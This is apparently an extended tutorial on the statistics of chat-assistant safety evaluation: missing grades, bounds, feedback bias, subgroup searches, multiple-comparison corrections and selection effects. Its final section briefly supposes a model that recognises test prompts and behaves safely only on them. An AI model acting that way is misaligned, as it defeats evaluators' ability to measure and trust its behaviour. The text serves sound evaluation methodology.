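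A *doubly robust* estimator combines a model of which grades are missing with a model of the grades themselves, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that such an estimator reduced the bias in average human ratings of chat messages. But in its simulation, whether a rating was missing depended on the earlier conversation, which was available to the estimator. If graders had skipped messages because of the rating they would have given, both models would have lacked necessary information.

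Imputation also makes it easy to overstate precision. If the company treated its 20 imputed grades as real, it would calculate a standard error of about 5 percentage points for the cell. The correct figure is 7.7 points, because the whole Yoruba estimate comes from 10 responses. *Classification and regression trees*, part of an online textbook on missing data, criticises a popular tree-based program for this, saying it "invents information". *Multiple imputation* avoids the problem by filling the gaps several times with random draws from the plausible values and adding the variation between the versions to the standard error.

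### Living with wide bounds

If a share g of cases have a grade and those fail at rate p, the failure rate for all cases is between gp and gp + (1 − g). In the cell, g is two-thirds and p is 15%, so the bounds are 10% and 43%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the width of the range always equals the share of missing grades. Assuming that grades are missing at random replaces the range with one number, but the conclusion is then only as credible as that assumption. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes such bounds as sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more information or further assumptions.

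The range of 10% to 43% describes only these 60 prompts and does not include sampling error. Taking the low end of the Wilson interval for 6 failures in 60 and the high end for 26 in 60 widens the range to about 5% to 56%.

Running more prompts reduces only the chance error. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024), a paper about election polls, gives a formula for the worst-case typical error of an estimate placed in the middle of the bounds:

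½ √(g² / N + (1 − g)²),

where N is the number of cases with an answer. With 40 graded responses and a third of the grades missing, this is 17.5 points. With 4,000 graded responses and a third still missing, it is 16.7 points. The company would gain far more by hiring someone who reads Yoruba.

Many researchers find bounds too pessimistic to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used them for missing survey data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often so conservative. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to causal inference and other problems in economics. *AMEL* calculated two extreme cases for its missing answers and called neither plausible, because every missing answer would have to distort the result in the same direction. This objection is fair when missing answers have varied causes, but it is weaker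 in a safety test where one cause dominates, such as graders avoiding harmful content, because that would push most of the missing grades the same way.

Bounds can also show how many of the ungraded responses would have to be failures to change a decision. With a limit of 3% on the failure rate in real use, the company would exceed the limit if five or more of the 20 ungraded responses had failed. Five in 20 is 25%, which is higher than the 15% failure rate among all graded responses but lower than the 30% among graded Yoruba ones. The company therefore has good reason not to claim that it meets the limit.

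Knowing why each grade is missing can narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which estimated how common HIV was in Malawi, separated people who had moved away from people whose results might be missing because of their HIV status. Moving was plausibly unrelated to infection, so only the other missing results needed worst-case treatment. Suppose that 12 of the company's 20 missing grades were lost in a server outage and the other eight are missing because the responses were ungradable. Setting aside the 12 leaves 48 responses, with a failure rate between 6 / 48 and 14 / 48, or 12.5% to 29%. The failure rate in real use is then between 2.55% and 3.9%. This works if the outage hit at random, but it would be wrong for timeouts caused by the assistant writing a very long answer.

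### When only some users leave feedback

User feedback is an extreme case of missing grades. Most chat assistant users never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and annoyed users may be more likely to click than satisfied ones. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tests how well statistical models can correct for the resulting bias.

They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored model responses from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. By that standard, 62.5% of responses were satisfactory. They sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated users who rated only some responses. Satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of leaving a rating, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

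The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points. "Weak priors" covers four models that were given little or no information about how satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in leaving ratings.

| Maximum factor for dissatisfied users | Simple average of ratings | Reweighted by topic | Models with weak priors | Model told about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.8–10.9 | 12.5 |
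| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 13.0–26.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 22.2–33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 16.4–35.9 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the simple average's error as 25 to 43 points across these settings, but the errors in the paper's results start at 2.5 points. Reweighting by topic worked almost perfectly when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to leave ratings, because ratings were missing at random within each topic. Reweighting failed when dissatisfaction affected who left ratings.

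No model can solve this problem from the ratings alone. Let q be the share of satisfactory responses in a topic, and r₊ and r₋ the chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. With n conversations, the expected counts are

thumbs-up = n q r₊ and thumbs-down = n (1 − q) r₋.

That is two equations with three unknowns. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings equally often, a third of the responses were satisfactory. If r₊ is 10% and r₋ is 20%, half were. If r₊ is 7% and r₋ is 35%, about 71% were. All three explanations fit the counts exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the estimate of q is right.

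The successful model added outside knowledge. It started from estimates that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so, and it allowed for considerable variation. Morandi and Viswanathan then repeated the simulation 50 times with a maximum factor of 10. The informed model's 95% intervals contained the true value every time, but they were typically 40 points wide. A simpler model that ignored the effect of dissatisfaction had intervals about 6 points wide, and none of them contained the true value.

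The correction came from this added knowledge, which was unusually accurate because the prior's 7% is exactly the average of the 2% to 12% range used in the simulation. When dissatisfied users were no more likely than others to respond, the same prior made the estimate much worse than the simple average.

A real company would have to estimate these numbers. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest doing so from the feedback counts, assuming that about half of all responses are satisfactory. For the 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down above, this gives r₊ = 10% and r₋ = 20%, and putting those rates back into the equations gives q = 50%, the figure assumed at the start. They argue that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality. But wide priors only make the answer less certain and don't supply the missing third equation.

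Grading a random sample of conversations provides an estimate of the true rate. With 200 randomly chosen conversations and a true rate of 62.5%, the standard error would be about 3.4 percentage points, smaller than any of the informed model's errors in the table. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend a small graded set as a check. Safety evaluations also require one because users may like a harmful answer, as the Chatbot Arena votes showed.

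Their study also had missing descriptions. The clustering program couldn't place 9,768 of the 20,000 responses in any topic, and the researchers dropped them. The results therefore apply only to the remaining 51%, which would be a serious limitation if an assistant fails mostly on unusual requests.

### Prompts that disappear before the test

Cases can also be lost before they reach the model under test. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* used language models to rewrite prompts in the style of invented people. One of these models refused to rewrite 10% of the prompts in a programming test and 21% of those in a common-sense test, but none in a set of conversational questions. It refused mainly when it struggled to understand the original prompt or when its safety rules blocked the prompt.

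The researchers post-stratified by difficulty because they suspected that hard prompts were more likely to be lost, though they did not measure this. Their correction works if the surviving prompts resemble the lost ones within each of ten difficulty levels. That is doubtful for prompts blocked by safety rules, because a prompt can be easy to answer and still concern a sensitive subject. If a company rewrote a safety test this way, it could lose the most dangerous prompts and keep a harmless set with the right mix of difficulty.

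In a further check, two models screened out rewrites that no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. They disagreed on about 15% of cases. The researchers added back different shares of these disputed cases and used the spread in results as an error range. Including any of them lowered measured performance about 88% of the time, so excluding them all had made the tested models look more robust than they were. The error range is narrower than worst-case bounds because it covers only prompts on which the checkers disagreed.

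### How decision trees handle missing features

When a tree splits on a feature that some cases lack, it needs a rule for where to send those cases. There are three common approaches.

When a feature is missing, a *surrogate split* uses another feature that divides the cases in nearly the same way. If a prompt's language is unknown, the tree might use the country of the user's account. This keeps every case in the analysis, but the substitute will be wrong for someone in London who writes in Yoruba.

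The tree can also treat "missing" as a value, which avoids filling in the missing data. GUIDE, a program by the statistician Wei-Yin Loh, tries sending the cases without a value to the left, to the right or into a branch of their own, and keeps whichever option reduces the squared error most.

Finally, the analyst can impute the feature before growing the tree. Two standard programs for this are MICE, which predicts each incomplete variable from the others in turn, and AMELIA, which assumes that all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution.

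*Classification and Regression Tree Methods for Incomplete Data from Sample Surveys* (Loh, Eltinge and colleagues, 2016) compared these approaches on the US Consumer Expenditure Survey. The task was to estimate the average income from interest and dividends in 4,609 households, 1,771 of which had not given a figure. Another 630 variables were available to help predict the missing figures, though 124 of those also had gaps. The ten methods included MICE, AMELIA, single trees, forests and the plain average of the available answers.

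The plain average was $2,009, and the other estimates ranged from $1,886 to $2,201. MICE worked only with a hand-picked set of 19 variables. AMELIA ran for 33 days with all 630 variables without producing a result. Also with all 630, the tree methods took between 5 seconds and 29 minutes, except for a tree-based version of MICE.

Nobody knows the true average, so Loh and colleagues also ran simulations. They filled in the missing incomes, deleted some values again and drew samples of 230 to 1,152 households. GUIDE forests best combined low bias with low overall error. AMELIA had the least bias where it worked, but the largest overall error in some settings. MICE had the largest bias and error at the two smaller sample sizes. A single regression tree with surrogate splits was sometimes more biased than the plain average.

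This comparison somewhat favours GUIDE, because the researchers used GUIDE forests both to fill in the simulated incomes and to choose which to delete. The deletions also depended only on recorded variables, so the incomes were missing at random by design. The study is strong evidence that trees remain usable when hundreds of variables are incomplete, but weaker evidence that their estimates are the most accurate.

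*Missing Data, Imputation and Regression Trees* (Loh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) responds to Roderick Little, a statistician who specialises in missing data and had doubted that one survey could support general conclusions. The study deleted 5% or 20% of the feature values in 24 complete datasets and compared nine prediction methods. GUIDE forests always ranked in the top half, while RPART, the program that uses surrogate splits, never did. RPART also ranked in the bottom half when the researchers imputed the missing values first, so surrogate splits can't fully explain its poor results. In a separate simulation, MICE gave unbiased estimates when its assumptions were correct. The GUIDE estimates were biased, but the bias tended to shrink as the sample grew.

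Little also argued that treating "missing" as a value amounts to assuming that values are missing not at random. Loh and colleagues answered that GUIDE needs no such assumption because it never fills in missing values. They are right about prediction, where it is enough to know that cases without an age tend to fail. But an evaluator who wants the failure rate for teenagers can't tell how many of the cases in a leaf labelled "age missing" are teenagers.

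### When "missing" marks a failing group

Suppose the company in the example also records each user's region, but the region is missing for 200 of the 2,000 test cases. Twelve of those 200 failed (6%), compared with 22 of the other 1,800 (1.2%). A split on whether the region is missing reduces the squared deviation by 0.41, more than the 0.24 for language or the 0.21 for length, so the tree would make this split first.

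The other ways of handling the gap would hide this group. Dropping the 200 cases would remove more than a third of all failures and lower the test average from 1.7% to 1.2%. Labeling them with the most common region would mix their failures with that region's. If the region had 1,000 cases with 12 failures, adding the 200 would raise its rate from 1.2% to 2.0%, without showing that they caused the increase.

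There is good reason to expect missing features to be correlated with failures. A language detector may return no answer for prompts that mix languages or contain coded text, and people trying to get around safety training use both. People who hide their location may also ask different things from those who don't.

The reason a value is missing therefore matters. The expenditure survey has variables that separate "not applicable" from "refused or didn't know". The age of the respondent's spouse is missing for about 40% of households, often because there is no spouse. For a chat assistant, a missing age could mean that the user declined to give one or that the request came from another program. If an evaluator records these reasons as separate values, the tree can treat them differently.

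A branch for missing values can also mislead. If a logging fault deleted the regions for one week, and the company tested harder prompts that week, the "region missing" group will have a high failure rate in the test but will not reappear in real use. The error is more serious when the feature is recorded after the response. If the assistant asks for the user's age at the end of a conversation, people who received a bad answer may leave without replying. The "age missing" group will then have a high failure rate because bad answers caused the ages to be missing.

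When missingness carries no information, giving missing values their own branch in a decision tree only adds noise. *Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) tested a tree that doesn't treat missingness as informative. It did better than the other methods when values were missing completely at random and worse when missingness was related to the outcome. A hybrid that could use either approach did well in both cases, so it is the safer choice when nobody knows why values are missing.

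### Groups inferred from a proxy

Companies often don't know a user's age, education or ethnicity, so they infer it from a proxy such as writing style or location. Random errors in these inferences usually make groups look more alike than they are. A proxy can also make groups look more different than they are, because the assistant may respond to the proxy itself.

Suppose 20% of users are teenagers, and a company labels anyone who writes informally as a teenager. In fact, 60% of teenagers and 20% of adults write that way. The true gap in failure rates could be much smaller or much larger than the measured one:

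| What drives failures | Teenagers | Adults | Labelled "teenager" | Labelled "adult" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal writing (5%, otherwise 1%) | 3.4% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Being a teenager (5%, otherwise 1%) | 5.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

When style causes the failures, the proxy makes a real gap of 1.6 points look like 4 points. When something else about teenagers causes them, such as the subjects they ask about, the proxy makes a real gap of 4 points look like 1.3. The company can't tell from the labelled test results which is happening, so it needs the true ages of some users, ideally a random sample.

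The invented people in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* could be misread in the same way. Fourteen personas were among the worst quarter on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models tested, and nine of them were described as not having finished high school. This doesn't show that the models served real people with little schooling worse by the measured amount, because a language model invented how such people write. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* warns against that reading and reports features of the text instead. Prompts from the worst personas had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty than those from the best.

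An evaluator who has only a proxy for group membership should name the group by what they observed. For example, others can check the result "fails on 5% of informally written prompts", and an engineer can act on it, but "fails on 5% of prompts from teenagers" may be false.

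## How many of the subgroups found are chance findings?

A search through many groups will often turn up an alarming failure rate even if the assistant fails equally often everywhere. Suppose every group of 40 test cases truly fails at 1.7%, the average in the invented example. A single group then shows four or more failures, a measured rate of at least 10%, with a probability of only 0.0047. But the probability that at least one of 200 independent groups does so is

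1 − (1 − 0.0047)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Groups in a real test set overlap, so the probability is usually somewhat lower, but a report of "one group with a 10% failure rate" would still mean little.

The result for long prompts in other languages is much harder to explain by chance. If their true failure rate were 1.7%, the probability of six or more failures in 40 cases would be about 0.00006. Multiplying by 200 to account for the number of groups gives 0.011, still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

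### Counting the groups searched

This multiplication should use the number of groups the search could have reported. Ten yes-or-no features give 20 rules with one condition and 180 with two, for a total of 200. A company that searches all of them and reports one should still multiply by 200, because any of the 200 could have stood out by chance.

*Expect the Unexpected*, a data mining paper by van Leeuwen and Ukkonen, attributes this point to the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who made it in 2007. The count should also include groups that a search skips to save time, because the search would have reported any that had looked bad enough.

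Allowing a third condition would add 960 rules to the company's search. The corrected probability for the same six failures would then be 0.065, so the finding would no longer pass. Readers therefore can't judge a subgroup finding unless they know how many rules the evaluator searched.

Some of the search for subgroups is hard to count, because an evaluator may try several cut-offs for a "long" prompt, switch graders, or rerun a clustering with more clusters. Bi and colleagues warn that correcting the final test doesn't account for these choices if the evaluator made them after looking at the results.

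### False groups and exaggerated rates

Searching for subgroups can lead evaluators to report a problem that doesn't exist, or to overestimate the failure rate of a group that really is worse than average. They overestimate it because they are more likely to notice a group when chance has added to its failures.

The table shows what happens if an evaluator reports any group with at least four failures in 40 cases.

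| True failure rate | Chance of being reported | Average measured rate when reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 14% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 58% | 13.2% |
| 15% | 87% | 16.3% |

The reported rates look similar for groups whose true rates differ by a factor of six. A stricter threshold produces fewer false groups but exaggerates the reported rates more. If the evaluator required six failures, a group with a true rate of 10% would have an average measured rate of 17% when it was reported.

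This exaggeration can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a group's true failure rate is 5%, but the report lists it as 11%. The company changes the assistant and retests the group with new prompts. The measured rate will probably fall to around 5% even if the change did nothing.

### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed error probability by the number of groups tested. With 200 groups and a limit of 5%, a group is reported only if its p-value is at most 0.00025. This keeps the probability of reporting even one false group at or below 5%, however much the groups overlap.

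The Bonferroni correction reduces *power*, the chance of detecting a real problem. Without it, three failures in 40 cases would be enough to report a group. A group with a true failure rate of 15% would reach that number 95% of the time, but about six of 200 ordinary groups would reach it too. With the correction, a group needs six failures, and the chance of detecting the 15% group falls to 57%.

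A less strict approach limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported groups that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα / m,

where m is the number of groups and α is the permitted share of false reports. It then reports the k groups with the smallest p-values. With 200 groups and α = 10%, a group that stands out alone needs a p-value of 0.0005. If ten groups stand out, the threshold rises to 0.005, so four failures in 40 cases are enough. The price is that about one of the ten reports may be false.

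*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) recommends this approach for flagging problems, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a false assurance. Cherian and Candès prove that it works in large samples for pass-or-fail outcomes even when groups overlap, provided no group is vanishingly small and the rate used for comparison is known. They used it to look for groups in which COMPAS, the reoffending score, wrongly labelled people as high risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Nearly every group of defendants under 25 met that threshold.

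The limit on false reports can be less reassuring when groups overlap. If the assistant has one real problem with Yoruba prompts, the search may report "Yoruba", "Yoruba and long" and "Yoruba and medical" as three correct findings. Each one loosens the threshold for reporting unrelated groups. An evaluator should also say how many separate problems the reported groups represent.

### Shuffling the grades and searching again

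A *permutation test* measures what the search would find by chance. The evaluator shuffles the grades among the test cases, leaves the features in place, and reruns the whole search, repeating this, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles in which the best group scored at least as well as the best group in the real data.

A permutation test that repeats the subgroup search on shuffled grades limits the chance of reporting any subgroup when failure is unrelated to every feature. It usually loses less power than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for overlap, so 50 nearly identical groups don't count as 50 separate chances. It also accounts for every automated step that the evaluator repeats after each shuffle, including pruning and the choice of cut points. If several test cases come from the same template or prompt, the evaluator has to keep their grades together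 when shuffling.

However, the test compares the results with what would be expected if no feature mattered. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen argue that this comparison is often too weak, because the groups a search can describe differ greatly from random sets of cases. For example, if the assistant does fail more often in other languages, any feature correlated with language, such as the time of day, may pass the test.

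An evaluator who already knows about the language problem can shuffle grades within each language. A group that still stands out must differ in some way other than language.

When groups are found by clustering, shuffling may not reproduce how the clusters arose, particularly if the clustering used the responses. Bi and colleagues describe an alternative that generates artificial data with no real clusters and runs the complete analysis on it. This works only to the extent that the artificial data resembles the real data.

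### Why a 5% limit at each split doesn't cover the tree

Some trees, including the unfairness tree, test every split and stop when no feature passes. If there are no real differences between subgroups, limiting the chance of a false first split to 5% also limits the chance of any false split to 5%, because the tree can't continue without the first one. The unfairness tree's error rate was close to 5% in simulations of this situation.

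Once the tree has made some real splits, it tests each resulting group separately. Suppose three levels of real splits leave eight groups, with no further differences inside any of them. If each group has a 5% chance of a false split, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

Neher and Wolfson describe the differences measured in the unfairness tree's leaves as exploratory, because a search for differences produced those leaves. A significant split therefore doesn't make the failure rate shown in a leaf reliable.

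### Searching in one half and testing in the other

*Sample splitting* avoids these problems by dividing the test cases at random before the search. The evaluator finds groups in one half and estimates their failure rates in the other. The second half gives valid results however complicated the search was, even if someone found the groups by reading prompts. The evaluator has to correct only for the number of groups tested in the second half, as long as nobody changes the rules after seeing that half. All versions of a prompt must stay in the same half.

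Splitting the data makes estimates for small groups much less precise. Each half would have about 20 long prompts in other languages. If three of the 20 in the second half failed, the failure rate would still be 15%, but its 95% interval would widen from 7–29% to about 5–36%.

Splitting the 40 cases in half would also make the search more likely to miss the real group. Suppose the first half is used to select any group with at least two failures in 20 cases. A group with a true failure rate of 15% would be selected 82% of the time, but about nine of the other 199 groups would be selected by chance. With ten groups to test, the second half would require at least three failures in 20, which the real group would reach 60% of the time. The real group would therefore pass both stages about 49% of the time, compared with 57% for Bonferroni on all 40 cases.

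Splitting therefore isn't always more powerful than correcting for every group searched. It is most useful when nobody can count the groups, and it also gives failure rates that the search hasn't inflated.

Cherian and Candès suggest a version of this for searches with an unlimited number of possible groups. Their procedure grows a tree on one part of the data, treats each leaf as a candidate group, and tests the leaves on the other part while controlling the false discovery rate.

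### Allowing for the way the tree chose its groups

Another approach uses all the data both to find subgroups and to test them, and adjusts the statistics for the search. Suppose a tree makes a certain split only when the gap in failure rates exceeds 3 points. A gap of 3.5 points would then be unremarkable, because every dataset that produced that split would have a gap of more than 3. The test should therefore compare the observed gap with those in other datasets that would have led to the same split.

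Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, work this out for ordinary regression trees. For two neighbouring groups with an observed gap D, their p-value is

P(|D*| ≥ |D| given that the tree still makes this split),

where D* is the gap that chance would produce if the groups had the same true average. They hold the rest of the data fixed, vary the gap, and calculate which values would still lead to the same two groups.

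Neufeld and colleagues simulated trees with up to three levels, using 200 cases and ten features. Ordinary 95% intervals for a group's average, which did not account for the search, contained the true value 89% of the time at the first level but only 65% at the second. For the gap between neighbouring groups, the figures were 83% and 41%. Neufeld and colleagues' own intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level. Their method also detected more real splits than sample splitting did, because it grew the tree on all the cases.

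Its intervals can be extremely wide, though, especially deep in the tree and when small changes in the data would produce a different tree. The width reflects real uncertainty, but it may leave an evaluator with no useful estimate. *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees* (2024) introduces randomized regression trees, which add random noise to the scores of candidate splits to try to overcome the limits of both this method and sample splitting.

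Most safety tests also violate Neufeld and colleagues' assumption that outcomes follow a normal distribution with the same variance everywhere. Pass-or-fail grades are far from normally distributed, and their variance depends on the failure rate. With six failures in 40 cases, the stated 95% shouldn't be relied on.

### Making a claim about every group

To claim that no group has a failure rate above some limit, a company needs *simultaneous bounds*, which are all correct together with a stated probability. Such claims are hard to support for small groups. If an evaluator planned to examine only one group and found no failures in 40 cases, the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be 7%. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups, it would be 19%.

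Cherian and Candès calculate tighter bounds by repeatedly resampling the test cases with replacement. In each resample, they scale the errors so that small groups don't dominate, then record the largest error across all the groups. A high percentile of these largest errors sets the bounds for every group. Because each resample covers all the groups, the method accounts for their overlap.

One artificial example used 4,000 cases to check prediction ranges designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time on average. A scale from 0 to 5 was divided into 1,275 overlapping intervals, and a lower bound on how often the ranges were right was calculated for each. With 95% confidence, the ranges were right at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2.

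The method can't make up for a lack of data in very small groups. In Cherian and Candès's example, groups below 1% of the data had extra-wide margins, and halving the size of such a group would make its margin four times as wide. The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation with 200 cases, bounds meant to all be correct 90% of the time were all correct 81% of the time. Rare failures would probably require considerably larger samples.

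### Do multilevel models make corrections unnecessary?

The statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima have argued that people who use multilevel models usually don't need to worry about multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction raises the evidence needed to call a result significant but leaves an extreme estimate unchanged, whereas the partial pooling in a multilevel model moves the estimate towards the others, which directly reduces exaggeration.

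With the earlier prior, which carries the weight of 25 cases, a group with four failures in 40 has a pooled failure rate of 6.9%, compared with a raw rate of 10%. If that prior correctly describes how groups vary, 6.9% is the average true rate of all groups with this result, whether the evaluator looked at one group or picked the worst of 200.

If all 200 groups truly fail at 1.7%, an estimate of 6.9% is about four times too high. A model fitted to the 200 groups would have a good chance of detecting that they barely differ, and would then pull the estimate much closer to 1.7%. But pooling can also hide a truly exceptional group, as described earlier.

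Multilevel models also don't guarantee that the probability of a false report stays below 5%, which a regulator may require. Bi and colleagues add that partial pooling doesn't correct a badly specified model. Partial pooling is therefore a good way to decide which groups to investigate and to estimate how bad they are, but a claim that a particular group exceeds a limit needs evidence that depends less on the prior.

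### Scores inflated by tuning on the test

The same kind of exaggeration occurs when developers use test items to choose a system's instructions and then report the winning score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open-weight language models and mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Automatic tuners produced a shortlist of instructions for each model, and the researchers compared ways of reporting the result on a separate set of questions.

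SIREN first freezes the shortlist. It then divides the evaluation questions into two halves, using one half to weight each set of instructions and the other to measure the weighted performance. It repeats this for ten different splits and averages the results. Its statistical guarantees apply only to the frozen shortlist, not to a search that continues during the evaluation.

On the full evaluation set, the best set of instructions scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value. SIREN's average differences from that value were between −0.20 and +0.08 points. But the reference value was calculated with SIREN's weighting rule, which gave a set of instructions scoring 35% only about 10% more weight than one scoring 25%. This made the reference value close to an average over the shortlist, so a well-chosen set of instructions should score above it even if its score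 isn't inflated.

Another method in the study gives a fairer comparison. It repeatedly picked a winner on one half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winners' scores on the full set. Even this gap may be partly due to worse choices made with half as many questions. Using the same questions to pick and score a winner therefore seems to have raised its score by less than a point, which could still matter when two systems are nearly tied. In controlled simulations, the inflation grew with the number of candidates.

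If engineers adjust the chat assistant's instructions until the six failing prompts pass, a new score on the same 40 prompts is weak evidence of how the assistant handles other long prompts in other languages.

### When a correction hides a severe failure

Strict corrections make it easy to miss serious problems in small groups. The table shows the chance of detecting a group's true failure rate of 15% when the usual rate is 1.7% and the evaluator applies a Bonferroni correction for 200 groups.

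| Cases in the group | Failures needed | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 17% |
| 40 | 6 | 57% |
| 100 | 9 | 97% |

If three of 20 prompts about self-harm produced dangerous answers, the corrected p-value would be 0.90. Dismissing the result as "not significant" would be a bad mistake, because the three answers are dangerous whatever the group's failure rate is, and testing another 100 prompts would be a small effort compared with the possible harm.

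Reporting power beside the corrected results makes this problem visible. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) reports both in a comparison of how well two models predicted death in hospital across 158 prespecified groups of intensive-care patients. A group was high priority only if the models' AUCs clearly differed by more than 0.05 and a combined score for disagreement and death rate clearly exceeded a threshold.

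Nine groups had a clear difference in AUC, but none met the full rule, with or without correction for the number of groups. Of the 156 groups for which Adu Bonsu could calculate power, only 57 had enough patients. These included 75% of the groups defined by one feature, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. The group with the highest combined score, heart patients aged 80 or over, had too few patients. Adu Bonsu rightly says that the empty high-priority list isn't evidence that no important disagreement exists.

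The study also shows that relaxing the rules for small groups wouldn't be enough. In simulations with 25 patients and no true difference, the procedure reported a difference 60.6% of the time, about twice as often as its formula predicted. The ranking of groups was also unstable. Its correlation with a ranking by the size of the models' disagreement in separate data was only 0.03, although the two rankings didn't measure exactly the same thing.

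An evaluator can make severe failures easier to detect by giving the groups that concern them a larger share of the permitted error before seeing any results. Suppose ten of the 200 groups concern severe harms and share half of the 5%, while the other 190 share the rest. A severe-harm group with 40 cases then needs five failures to be flagged instead of six, which raises the chance of detecting a true failure rate of 15% from 57% to 74%. Other groups of that size still need six, so in this example their failures are no harder to detect.

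### A lenient search followed by a fresh test

The search and the final claim have different purposes, so they don't need the same standard of evidence. A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Search the existing test results leniently. Rank the groups by their pooled failure rates and the severity of the failures, and choose a few to investigate. Record how many groups the search covered.
2. Write down the exact rule for each chosen group, the grading instructions, the number of new cases, and the result that would count as confirmation. Register this plan before collecting any data.
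3. Draw new prompts at random from real requests that fit each rule. Graders shouldn't know which group had raised concern.
4. Correct for the number of groups in the plan. Report the failure rates from the new cases alone, including those of groups that turn out to be ordinary.

Suppose the company chooses five groups and tests 100 new prompts from each. With a Bonferroni correction for five groups, the company would need at least six failures in a group to show that its failure rate is above 1.7%. A group with a true rate of 15% would almost certainly reach six failures, and one with a true rate of 10% would do so 94% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, the chance is only 38%, so the company should test more prompts if it wants to detect failure rates that low.

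The company would need 12 failures instead of six to show that a group exceeds a 5% limit. A group with a true failure rate of 15% would reach 12 failures 84% of the time.

The fresh test uses 500 prompts, a quarter as many as the original, and concentrates them where they are most informative. Splitting the original data would have left only 20 long prompts in other languages for confirmation. New prompts also avoid repeating accidental flaws in the first test, such as a badly translated template that caused several of the failures.

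Passing the second test doesn't prove that a group is safe. With no failures in 100 new cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the group's failure rate would be about 3%, or 4.5% with a correction for five groups. The company should fix the severe failures found in the first search without waiting for the second test, because a dangerous answer can need correcting even when its group has an ordinary failure rate.

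## What can be learned when the test cases were chosen adversarially?

Many safety tests contain cases that someone chose because of how a model responded to them. Red teams, the people or programs that attack a model to expose its weaknesses, keep the prompts that work. Developers may prefer to publish the cases their model handles well. In both situations, whether the model fails affects which cases enter the test set, so selection isn't ignorable. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can also distort the results, even if the prompts are a random sample of real use.

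### Three ways to arrive at 15%

In the invented example, the assistant failed on 6 of 40 long prompts in other languages. The company could have got these figures in very different ways.

| Who or what distorted the result | What happened | Rate in the test | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red team | It ran 346 real prompts, found 6 failures, and kept all 6 plus a tenth of the 340 passes | 15% | 1.7% |
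| The developer | It ran 52 real prompts, found 18 failures and left out 12 of them | 15% | 35% |
| The model | It recognised 20 of the 40 prompts as tests and behaved safely on those, but failed on 6 of the other 20 | 15% | 30% |

Survey weights based on language and length can't correct any of these. All 40 cases have the same recorded features, so each gets a weight of 4, and the estimated failure rate in real use is 2.75% every time. With the other cells unchanged, the actual rate would be 1.7% for the red team's set, 4.3% for the developer's, and about 4% if the model had recognised half the tests.

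Recording more features of each test case would help only if those features fully explained which cases entered the set. They can't fully explain it when a tester keeps a prompt because the model failed on it. When the model causes the bias instead of the tester, the responses are unrepresentative even though the set of prompts is fine.

### Correcting the rate with an assumed L

The evaluator can still work out what the true rate would be for an assumed strength of selection. Let p be the true failure rate in a group, and suppose a failing case is L times as likely as a passing one to enter the test set. If passing cases enter with probability a, failing ones enter with probability La. The observed failure rate is then

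s = Lap / (Lap + a(1 − p)) = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p).

The overall chance of selection, a, cancels out. Selection multiplies the odds of failure by L, so the evaluator can undo it by dividing the observed odds by L. Solving for p gives

p = (s/L) / (s/L + 1 − s).

| Assumed L | True rate for long prompts in other languages | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 35% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 15% | 2.75% |
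| 2 | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

At L = 10, the assistant fails about 1.7% of the time in the group, the same as in the rest of real use. An L of 1/3 means failures were a third as likely as passes to enter the set, as when the developer left out 12 of the 18 failures.

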